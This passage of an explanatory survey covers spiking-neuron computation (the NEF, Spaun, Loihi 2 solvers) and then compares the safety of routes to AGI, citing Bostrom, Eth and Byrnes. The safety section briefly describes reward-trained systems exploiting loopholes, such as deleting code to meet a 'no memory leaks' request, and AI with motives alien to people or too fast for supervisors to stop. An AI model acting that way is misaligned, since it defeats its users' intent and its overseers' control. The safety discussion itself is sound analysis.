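With decoders of 0.01 for A and −0.01 for B, the estimate x̂ equals x. For example, if x is 0.5, A fires 50 times a second, and x̂ is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

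Real neurons don't respond in straight lines, so good decoders are harder to spot. The modeller therefore takes a set of sample values of x and looks for the decoders with the smallest total squared error:

Error = Σₓ (x − Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ)²

This is a least-squares problem, and *Floating-Point Multiplication Using Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) gives the standard solution:

d = Γ⁻¹Υ, where Γᵢⱼ = Σₓ aᵢ(x) aⱼ(x) and Υⱼ = Σₓ aⱼ(x) x

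Γ measures how much each pair of neurons fires together, and Υ measures how closely each neuron's firing follows x. Modellers usually add a small penalty for large decoders, so that a few stray spikes can't change the estimate much. They also smooth the spikes by letting each one's effect fade gradually, as at a real synapse.

### Computing with connection weights

The modeller can decode other functions of x from the same spikes. To get x² instead of x, the modeller uses x² as the target in the error formula and solves for new decoders. With samples at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the best decoder for both A and B is 0.009. This gives 0.9 when x is 1, which is close to the correct value of 1, but 0.45 when x is 0.5, where the correct value is 0.25.

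Adding two more neurons makes the estimate much more accurate. Suppose C starts firing when x rises above 0.5, at a rate of 100(x − 0.5), and D mirrors C below −0.5. With decoders of 0.005 for A and B and 0.01 for C and D, the estimate is exact at all five samples and off by at most about 0.06 between samples. Researchers expect that enough varied neurons could approximate any function to any desired accuracy, though *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning* (2017) cautions that nobody had proved this rigorously for spiking neurons.

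In a network, no separate component does the decoding. The modeller combines the decoders of one group with the encoders of the next to get the weight from neuron i to neuron j:

wᵢⱼ = αⱼ eⱼ·dᵢ

Suppose a neuron in the next group has a gain of 100 and an encoder of +1, and should respond to x². Its weight from A is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and its weight from C is 1. When x is 1, A fires 100 times a second and C fires 50 times, so the input is 0.5 × 100 + 1 × 50 = 100. A direct signal of x² = 1 would give the neuron the same input, so the connections compute the square.

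Connecting a group of neurons to itself gives it a memory. A synapse's current fades, but if the group keeps sending itself the value it represents, new current replaces what has leaked away. The decoders must be accurate, because if the group sends back only 99 percent of x through synapses with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the stored value falls to 37 percent of the original in 10 seconds. Bekolay, Bergstra and colleagues (2014) describe in *Nengo* how modellers can use such loops to reproduce any system of equations that specifies how quantities change over time. Their software, also called Nengo, does the compiling automatically.

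The method doesn't necessarily give the most efficient network. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) trains the equivalents of both the encoders and the decoders and suggests that this might achieve the same accuracy with fewer neurons, but doesn't compare the two methods directly.

### Symbols as vectors

Cognitive models such as ACT-R work with structures like "the colour is red" rather than single numbers. To represent these in neurons, a modeller can give each symbol its own vector and combine vectors by binding. The simplest kind of binding multiplies matching entries:

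COLOUR = (1, −1, 1, −1)

RED = (1, 1, −1, −1)

COLOUR × RED = (1, −1, −1, 1)

The result resembles neither of the originals, but multiplying it by COLOUR again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is RED. This works because every entry of COLOUR is 1 or −1, and either one multiplied by itself is 1.

To describe a red square, the modeller adds COLOUR × RED to SHAPE × SQUARE. Suppose the second product is (1, −1, −1, −1). The sum is then (2, −2, −2, 0), and multiplying it by COLOUR gives (2, 2, −2, 0). This is a noisy version of RED, but it is just as similar to (1, 1, −1, 1), which might be the vector for BLUE. Four dimensions are far too few because they allow only 16 vectors of this kind, many of them similar to each other.

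Random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost always very different from one another, so the noise rarely looks like a real symbol. For a sum of eight bound pairs with 50 dimensions, any particular wrong symbol has about a 3 percent chance of matching the result better than the right one does. If the vocabulary has 10,000 symbols, at least one wrong symbol will usually match better. With 500 dimensions, the chance for each wrong symbol is less than one in 100 million.

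Paul Smolensky's older scheme doesn't compress the product, so binding two 500-entry vectors takes 250,000 numbers. Eliasmith's group uses circular convolution, which Tony Plate introduced for this purpose and which keeps the result at 500 numbers. Circular convolution mixes all the entries of both vectors, but the Fourier transform turns it into multiplication of matching entries. The NEF version transforms both vectors, multiplies the matching entries in small groups of neurons, and transforms the result back. Bekolay and colleagues needed about half a million neurons to do this with 500 dimensions.

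### Spaun

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) describes Spaun, a brain simulation built with these methods from 2.5 million spiking neurons. Spaun receives images of 28 by 28 pixels through a single fixed eye and responds by writing with a simulated arm. Its neurons model about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas researchers usually distinguish in the brain.

Suppose Spaun has to remember the list 4, 3, 2, 6. Its visual system compresses each image into a much shorter vector, which another group of neurons converts into the vector for the number. Spaun then binds each number to its position and adds the results to its working memory:

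FOUR × P1 + THREE × P2 + TWO × P3 + SIX × P4

Here × stands for circular convolution. When a question mark appears, Spaun unbinds the positions one at a time and sends each number to the arm. A model of the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, selects the next step by controlling the flow of information between areas. It plays much the same role as the production rules in ACT-R.

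The same network does eight tasks, and an image of the letter A followed by a digit tells it which one to do. The comparisons in the table come from the 2012 paper and from Eliasmith, in *Building a Behaving Brain*:

| Task | Example | Comparison with people or animals |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Draw a digit in the style shown | None given |
| Recognition | Write the digit shown | 94% correct; people about 98% |
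| Learning from reward | Find the best of three options | Choices resemble those of rats |
| List memory | Write a list in order | 17 of 22 human averages within the model's margin of error |
| Counting | Count on from a number | Same time per count as people |
| Questions about a list | "What is in position 2?" | Predicts most errors in the middle |
| Finding a rule | 0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4; what does 0 0 1 4 become? | None given |
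| Completing a pattern | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 88% correct; people 89% |

The memory result is impressive because Spaun, like people, made more mistakes in the middle of a list than at either end, and the team did not tune it to these data. They took the rate at which its memory fades from other experiments. The last comparison is looser because people got their 89 percent on the five picture puzzles in a standard intelligence test that need this kind of reasoning, while Spaun saw patterns of digits. The team adjusted Spaun's score to make the two comparable.

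According to Mundy's *Real time Spaun on SpiNNaker*, a large computing cluster took 2.5 hours to simulate one second of Spaun. SpiNNaker, the Manchester machine built to simulate neurons in real time, was poorly suited to networks built with the NEF. Mundy found ways to run one of Spaun's main components on a twentieth of the processor cores, to reduce the traffic between cores, and to shrink the tables that direct that traffic. Together, these changes made it feasible to simulate Spaun in real time, 9,000 times faster than on the cluster.

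The team also acknowledged that Spaun could not learn a completely new task and that its concepts were mostly limited to the digits from 0 to 9. Its connection weights changed only in the reward task. The team had calculated nearly all of them in advance, so Spaun shows how a brain might do these tasks but not how it might develop the ability to do them. Two years later, Bekolay and colleagues accepted that the NEF had "not yet gathered significant empirical support" as a theory of the brain, partly because large models were so hard to build and run.

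*Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a successor with about 6.6 million neurons that performs 12 tasks. It can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, adapt when an unfamiliar force acts on its arm, and follow simple instructions. *How to build a brain* (Eliasmith, 2023) describes a demonstration in which the model is shown that 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 4, works out that the rule is to add 2, and later applies the rule to another list to get 6, 9 and 4. Eliasmith's group has also run the arm controller on neuromorphic hardware, where it learned to move a real robot arm holding an unfamiliar weight. But Spaun 2.0 recognises images less accurately than the best non-spiking networks, and Eliasmith described its question answering as "not super impressive".

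### Moving one model between chips

Nengo can compile the same model for different machines, but much other neuromorphic software works with only one chip. Programmers of conventional computers rarely face this problem, because a compiler can translate their programs for almost any processor. Youhui Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for neuromorphic hardware in *A system hierarchy for brain-inspired computing* (*Nature*, 2020), partly because they hoped it would help the development of AGI.

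Their hierarchy has three layers. In the top layer, software, a programmer describes a task without reference to any chip. They describe the bottom layer, hardware, as a general neuromorphic design rather than a specific product. A compiler in the middle translates the program into basic operations that the hardware can perform.

For this to work, the hardware has to be able to run whatever the compiler gives it. A conventional computer meets this requirement because it is universal, or Turing-complete, and *Neuromorphic Computing is Turing-Complete* (2021) argues that neuromorphic computers are too. Zhang and colleagues ask only for approximate answers. They call a system "neuromorphic complete" if, for any computable function f and any permitted error ε, it can compute a function F that satisfies

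|F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε

for every valid input x. Approximation is often good enough for the tasks that brains do well, and allowing it gives engineers an extra choice. The four neurons that computed x², for example, had a maximum error of about 0.06. Twenty neurons with evenly spaced thresholds would reduce it to 0.0025. An engineer can therefore save neurons wherever precision doesn't matter. But the definition guarantees only that some approximation exists, and a chip might need an impractical number of neurons to achieve it.

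The Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation, which Jens Pedersen and colleagues published in 2024, is a common format for describing a spiking network as a set of standard parts and the connections between them. It defines each part by an equation but doesn't specify how a machine should solve it. For example, it might record that a leaky neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. One simulator might then multiply the neuron's voltage by 0.95 every millisecond, while another uses the more exact 0.9512.

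Small differences like this add up, so the same model can produce slightly different spikes on different machines. Pedersen and colleagues tested three networks on seven simulators and four digital chips. The format makes it much easier to move a model between machines and compare results, but each chip's memory and precision still limit what it can run.

A chip's limits can ruin a network that works well in simulation. Chen and colleagues ran an image classifier on Darwin3 and found that the sums inside one network could exceed the largest number that 16 bits can hold. Accuracy on ImageNet fell below 2 percent until they rescaled the sums to fit.

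### From an equation to Loihi 2

Theilman and Aimone (2025), in *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, provide an unusually complete example of going from a problem to a chip. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, and their problem was the Poisson equation, which describes electric and gravitational fields among other things:

∇²u = f

Here u is the unknown quantity at each point, f is a known source, and ∇² measures how u curves. In their main test, u was zero around the edge of a disk and f was −20 everywhere inside. The exact solution is u = 5(1 − x² − y²), so they could check their results against it.

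Engineers usually solve such equations with the finite element method. They divide the disk into a mesh of small triangles and solve for u at each corner. This turns the equation into a large set of simultaneous equations, Ax = b. Each corner interacts directly only with its neighbours, so nearly all the entries in the matrix A are zero. That suits a neuromorphic chip, because each neuron needs few connections however large the mesh is.

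A computer can solve these equations by repeatedly correcting a guess. Take the pair 2x − y = 1 and −x + 2y = 1, starting with x and y at zero. Both left-hand sides are too small by 1, so the computer adds half of that shortfall to x and y, making each 0.5. Adding half of the remaining shortfall each time gives 0.75, then 0.875, approaching the solution, x = y = 1.

Theilman and Aimone's network makes similar corrections with spikes. Each corner of the mesh has 8 or 16 neurons. Half of them raise the corner's value slightly when they spike, the other half lower it, and without spikes the value decays towards zero. The entries of A set the weights between neighbouring corners, and b sets a constant input to each neuron. Each neuron can therefore compute the local error without any training, and it spikes when a spike would reduce that error.

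They based it on an existing model of the brain circuits that control movement, but that model never quite reached the right answer because it responded only to the current error. Similarly, a heater whose power depends on how cold the room is always settles slightly below the target temperature, because at the target it would switch off. They solved this by having each neuron also add up its past errors, so that even a small error eventually produces a full correction. Chou (2023), in *The Computational Lens*, proves that related spiking networks can solve least-squares problems, the kind the NEF solves to find its decoders.

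In simulation, averaging the network's output for 100 times as long reduced the error by a factor of 100, because the neurons coordinate the timing of their spikes and correct one another. If the output were just the right answer plus random noise, the error would have fallen only by a factor of 10. Measured against the exact answer, the simulated network was about as accurate as a conventional solver.

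The network was less accurate on the chip because Loihi 2 stores each weight in 8 bits. The rounding made the network's solutions differ from the conventional ones by about 4 percent on average and 8 percent at most. Some of the smallest networks never converged to a solution. But the errors did not grow much as the mesh got larger, up to nearly 1,000 corners on one chip.

The network also scaled well. On a system of 32 chips, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the run time, until there was too little work to divide among them. Theilman and Aimone calculated that more than 99 percent of the work could run in parallel. When they gave larger meshes proportionally more cores, the run time stayed almost the same.

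An ordinary processor using the best conventional method tested was still 10 to 20 times faster than Loihi 2 on the mesh of about 1,000 corners. Theilman and Aimone estimate that the processor used about 0.5 joules, compared with between 0.05 and 0.3 joules for Loihi 2. The 0.05-joule figure counts only the extra energy that the chip used while moving to a new solution. They did not measure the processor's energy use but assumed that it, a 2012 server model, drew 100 watts. The processor also solved the equations to a stricter standard, and would have needed less energy to produce an answer as rough as Loihi 2's. Loihi 2 may still save energy, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for scaling.

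### New abilities or new hosts

The Sandia solver runs a known method on new hardware. Like the fly brain on Loihi 2 and Chen and colleagues' classifier, it was judged against a conventional program. Chen and colleagues' method sends each number between neurons as a series of binary digits, and its main advantage is that the network is exactly as accurate as it was before the move.

This is almost inevitable when researchers begin with an algorithm and compile it. The NEF can find neurons that compute x² only because the modeller already knows what x² is. A compiled network is supposed to do the same thing as the original program, though it may be faster, more efficient or more brain-like.

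*Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of λ-Calculus β-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (Lazovskiy, Kazantsev and Stasenko, November 2026), for example, describes simulated spiking circuits that run the lambda calculus. This minimal programming language can in principle express any computation, and it works by substituting one expression into another. To find the next place for a substitution, the network must detect an "apply" symbol followed immediately by a "function" symbol. It delays the first signal by 8 milliseconds so that both reach a detector at once, as delay lines do in the owl's brain stem. Together the signals raise the detector's voltage to 1.26 times the threshold, while either one alone raises it to only 0.63 times.

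Lazovskiy and colleagues criticise the NEF for relying on the average firing of many neurons, whereas their circuits depend on the timing of individual spikes. Their network gave the same results as a conventional program in every test, including arithmetic and logic. This is good evidence that spiking neurons can manipulate symbols exactly, which some people have doubted, but the network did only what the conventional program could already do.

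Spaun has a better claim to novelty. Eliasmith argued that most AI systems of the time mastered a single ability, while Spaun could switch between very different tasks by recombining the same parts. This flexibility was unusual in 2012, but language models now switch between a far wider range of tasks without spikes or a model of the basal ganglia, so it is no longer a reason to prefer brain-like designs.

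Compiled models let scientists damage neurons and see how behaviour changes, which is impossible in a model made only of production rules because it has no neurons. Eliasmith's group built a related model that takes the same pattern-completion test as people, and ran hundreds of versions of it. The versions' scores formed a bell curve like the human one, and removing neurons, as ageing does, shifted the whole curve towards lower scores.

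The main difficulty for AGI is finding an algorithm to compile. The most general ones available are large trained networks, which suit these chips poorly in one important respect. Chen and colleagues point out that a transformer's attention mechanism has to combine numbers from many places at once, which a neuron that can access only its own nearby memory cannot do. Engineers therefore usually have to replace or redesign attention before the network can run on the chip.

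## Which route would be safer

A capable and cheap AGI could still be dangerous if its builders could not predict what it would do or control what it tried to achieve. Several writers have compared the routes to AGI on this basis, but their use of "neuromorphic AI" can be confusing. In the safety literature, the term usually means any AI built on principles copied from the brain, whatever chip it runs on. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, defines it as AI that takes most of its functionality from the human brain. A program on ordinary GPUs that learned the way the cortex does would count, while a transformer on Loihi 2 would not. The best-known safety argument is also about copied principles rather than chips. A few safety writers do mean the hardware, including Rager and Webster, who want safety researchers to study neuromorphic chips because these may help AI spread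 from data centres to small devices.

### Bostrom's ranking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), and in an article for The Conversation the same year, that the safest way to design an AI would be to work out mathematically how intelligence should operate, with little help from biology. Programmers could hardly build such a system without understanding it deeply, and they might be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

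Neuromorphic AI could succeed with much less understanding, because programmers might discover a few of the brain's principles, combine them, and find that the result worked. Bostrom compares this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. Whole brain emulation doesn't require deep understanding either, but an accurate copy of a particular person would keep that person's values. Neuromorphic AI is too messy for good mathematical guarantees, and it copies the brain too loosely to inherit anyone's compassion. Bostrom therefore ranks it the least safe of the three.

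People can understand a design and still find it unsafe. Mathematicians can define AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, in one line, and Bostrom thinks it would destroy the world if anyone could run it. But understanding a design gives people a chance to discover such a problem before they switch the machine on.

### Emulation and its by-products

Bostrom expected research on brain emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced an emulation, so the ranking does not necessarily favour such research. Emulating a brain requires good models of its neurons and circuits, and AI developers could use those models long before anyone had emulated a whole human brain.

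*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving all the problems of emulation would be very good for humanity, but that solving only 5 to 95 percent of them is much more likely and would be quite bad. It also warns against using machine learning to fill gaps in the data. The result might behave just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because its learning rules came from training rather than from a brain. Filling gaps this way makes the system more capable but weakens the reason to expect it to have human values. Even the simulated fly that found its way to odours needed manual corrections.

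Bostrom also has doubts about successful emulations. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on them, lists several. Preserving someone's values might take a more accurate copy than preserving their ability to work. Humans are often unkind, so human nature may be a poor template. Emulations would probably be followed by a more powerful designed AI, exposing humanity to two dangerous transitions instead of one.

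### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous kind, but disagrees with Bostrom about emulation. He plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain and gets a J-shaped curve. AI built from scratch, at the left end, is moderately safe. Safety falls at first as similarity increases, because the system becomes messier and harder to align with its designers' goals. Near the right end, copying the brain starts to copy human values too, and safety rises above that of AI built from scratch.

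To align an AI built from scratch, designers would have to learn how to give a machine any chosen goal and how to specify things like fairness and happiness in terms it could use. They wouldn't have to solve either problem for an emulation. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might not matter, and psychologists already have ways to detect antisocial tendencies. Eth thinks even a bad emulation would be less of an emergency than a misaligned AI built from scratch, because none of the world's 7 billion people with human-level intelligence had managed to take it over. He also thinks the brain's tangled design would make it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly.

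Eth accepts that the later move to designed AI would probably be the riskier transition, but he would rather have emulations handle it. They could think much faster than biological humans, perhaps 1,000 times as fast, an estimate he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. They could also supply far more examples and feedback from which an AI might learn human values. And if the public had a say in whom to upload, it would probably choose unusually ethical people.

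Eth himself gives a reason to doubt the last point. In the future Hanson describes, employers select emulations for profitability, and fierce competition could lead firms to neglect safeguards. Speed also has risks as well as benefits. If an emulation can think 1,000 times faster than its supervisors, they may struggle to stop it when something goes wrong, and Eth's argument that emulations would be easy to stop depends partly on their resemblance to ordinary people.

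Eth recommends developing nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record activity inside the synapses of a living brain. All three kinds of AGI need fast computers. Neuromorphic AI also needs an understanding of the brain's general principles, while emulation needs the details, which Eth doubts anyone can get without such probes. Electron microscopes show a brain's structure but destroy the brain. MRI is too coarse, and single-cell electrodes reach too few cells. Besides the main neurotransmitters, neurons communicate through about 200 less common chemicals and through electric fields. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had proposed combining destructive scans with laboratory experiments on neurons, but Eth thinks neurons in a dish may behave too differently from those in a brain.

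The probes would speed up neuromorphic AI as well as emulation, but Eth argues that their effect on the order of arrival matters most when two technologies would arrive close together. Suppose neuromorphic AI is 40 years away and emulation 42, and the probes would bring them forward by 3 and 6 years respectively. They would then arrive in 37 and 36 years, so emulation would come first. AI built from scratch relies on different research, so it will probably arrive well before both or well after both. If it is 20 or 60 years away, the probes don't change its place in the order.

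This reasoning is sound if emulation and neuromorphic AI are close together, but it has become less relevant. Eth counts extensions of machine learning as AI built from scratch, and by December 2026 those systems were far ahead. Fellous and colleagues estimate that a neuromorphic copy of a human brain is more than 20 years away, which suggests that probes will not decide which kind of AGI comes first.

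### Checking a cognitive model

Cognitive models offer a different kind of safety, because people can read their goals and memories. ACT-R keeps its current goal in a buffer, and a programmer can read its rules. Someone investigating a Soar agent can see which operators it considered and which preferences determined its choice. A trained network has no place where an inspector can look up its goal.

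Readable rules also make formal verification possible, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. In one method, model checking, software examines every state that a system can reach. Ganeriwala and colleagues explored model checking for the Common Model of Cognition, the design that ACT-R and Soar broadly share. They built three small models in both architectures and translated them for the model checker nuXmv. They wanted to prove that each model completes its task and always stops.

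Their simplest model is an agent that may be hungry, thirsty, both or neither, which gives four possible states. It eats if it is hungry, drinks if it is only thirsty, and otherwise stops. An agent that is both hungry and thirsty eats, then drinks, then stops. From the other three states it stops after at most one action, so it always finishes with both needs met. The puzzle with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug has 24 combinations of whole litres. If a model could fill and empty the same jug forever, a model checker could find the loop and show the programmer how it arises.

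Ganeriwala and colleagues did not run any automated verification, though. They translated the models by hand, which they found tedious and error-prone, and left out both the way Soar learns new rules and the randomness in ACT-R's memory. Other projects have gone further. In 2019 a different team automatically checked ACT-R models for deadlocks and faulty rules. In 2025 Ganeriwala and another group of co-authors translated a Soar agent, including its reinforcement learning, into nuXmv to check its safety properties.

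Larger models are harder to check because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. Model checkers can handle many states as a group, so large models can sometimes still be checked. Learning is a more basic problem, because a proof about a Soar agent may no longer apply once the agent learns a new rule. A proof also covers only what someone thought to specify. It can show that an agent always achieves its goal, but not that the goal is a good one, or that the agent is right when it records that it is no longer hungry.

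The larger drawback is that no cognitive architecture has come close to general intelligence. In a hybrid system, a language model can write rules for the Soar architecture. People can read and check those rules, but they can't check the language model in the same way. A proof about the rules therefore guarantees less when more of the system's ability comes from the language model.

### The systems that arrived

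The most general systems of December 2026 are trained networks, whose developers did not know in advance how they would work and still only partly understand them. They are closer to the brute-force path in Bostrom's 2014 article, which uses huge amounts of computation to make up for a lack of insight, than to the clean mathematical designs he hoped for. His example of brute force was genetic algorithms, and he considered that path undesirable for the same reason as neuromorphic AI.

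Bostrom also listed some principles of the brain that researchers already knew, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and hierarchical processing. Modern AI systems use all of these, so one could even call them neuromorphic in his sense. People can evidently build very capable systems of several kinds without understanding them. Bostrom was right to worry about this, but it is no longer a particular reason to avoid brain-like designs, because rival designs are messy too.

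Researchers can study trained networks and have identified some of their working parts, such as induction heads. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Steven Byrnes warns against relying on this for brain-like AGI, his term for AGI that learns and thinks using principles similar to the brain's. Such a system might have millions of learned concepts to examine and would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept pausing its system for inspection could lose out to a less careful one. Language models share much of this problem, but they are easier to study because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

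Byrnes thinks language models have another advantage: they get most of their abilities by imitating people. Suppose someone asks for a program without memory leaks. Deleting all the code would technically satisfy the request, but a language model will usually interpret the request as the person intended. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn much more from rewards, and systems trained that way often exploit such loopholes.

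Byrnes also argues that imitation prevents language models from discovering much that people haven't already worked out. That is hard to reconcile with AI systems' refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. If developers are getting such abilities by relying more on rewards, language models may be losing some of the safety advantage he sees in them.

### Whether a brain-like mind would have human values

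Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) that a machine built like a human mind would not, by default, care about what humans care about. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering subsystem contains innate reactions and supplies the rewards that shape what the rest of the brain learns.

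A human and a squirrel may have broadly similar learning algorithms, but the human brain rewards social status while the squirrel brain rewards burying nuts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how evolution added rewards for play, exploration and social bonding, which help an animal learn skills it will need later.

An AGI would probably need a few innate drives, such as curiosity, to learn at all. Byrnes thinks it would not need the instincts behind compassion, guilt and fairness. His main evidence is that some highly capable people seem to lack them. A sociopath can understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it without being motivated by it. Developers who wanted a capable machine quickly could therefore copy the brain's learning algorithm, add curiosity, and reward the system for something useful to them, such as increasing a bank balance. The resulting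 system would think somewhat like a person but have very different motives.

Some researchers suspect that social drives are essential for developing intelligence, in which case a brain-like AGI would need at least some of them. Byrnes's example of sociopaths shows that intelligence doesn't require normal compassion, but not that it could develop without any social drives. He accepts that sociopaths have some social instincts, and that an AGI may need an innate tendency to pay attention to people and language. Many evolutionary psychologists also reject the idea that the cortex starts out with almost no knowledge. If they are right, copying the cortex might reproduce more of human nature than Byrnes expects.

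His picture does help explain the J-shaped curve. An emulation would copy the whole brain, including the parts that make people care about one another, whereas neuromorphic AI might copy only the parts that make them intelligent. Cognitive models have the same gap, since a Soar agent can remember and plan in roughly human ways while pursuing whatever goal its programmer wrote.

### Copying social instincts

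An obvious remedy is to build human social instincts into the machine. Byrnes's *Two paths forward* describes this as one of two broad approaches; the other is to control an AGI's goals more directly. Humans show that social instincts can sometimes produce kindness, but nothing in nature shows that direct control is possible. Developers might even be able to strengthen compassion and leave out spite, though the two could be hard to separate.

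Raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough to make it behave morally, because a good upbringing works only on a mind that is disposed to respond to it. Wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes do not grow up to behave like humans. Even with the right instincts, an AGI would differ from any person in its body, its experiences and perhaps its intelligence, so its developers could not assume that it would turn out like a typical human. They would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behaviour.

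Nobody has such a theory. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, explains one reason the problem is hard. A child's brain has to learn what an insult is, so evolution could not fix in advance which neurons would represent one. Yet innate circuits somehow react when those neurons fire. Byrnes sketches a solution in which crude built-in detectors, such as visual ones in the brainstem, work together with learning in the amygdala, but this is still a hypothesis.

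Better maps of the brain might help. Marblestone and Payne point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think these circuits could give AI developers clues about what to reward. They also think that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may change its behaviour without changing its underlying drives.

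In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes supports brain mapping for a similar reason. A wiring map of the cortex would mostly show what one brain had learned, so it would reveal little about the learning algorithm. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be more useful, because they contain hundreds of specialised circuits that researchers would otherwise have to trace one by one. Byrnes wants scientists to understand these circuits well before the cortex, so that developers know how to make a brain-like AGI care about people before they know how to make one intelligent. But he says nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms are working on the cortex and other learning systems, which are also easier to understand.
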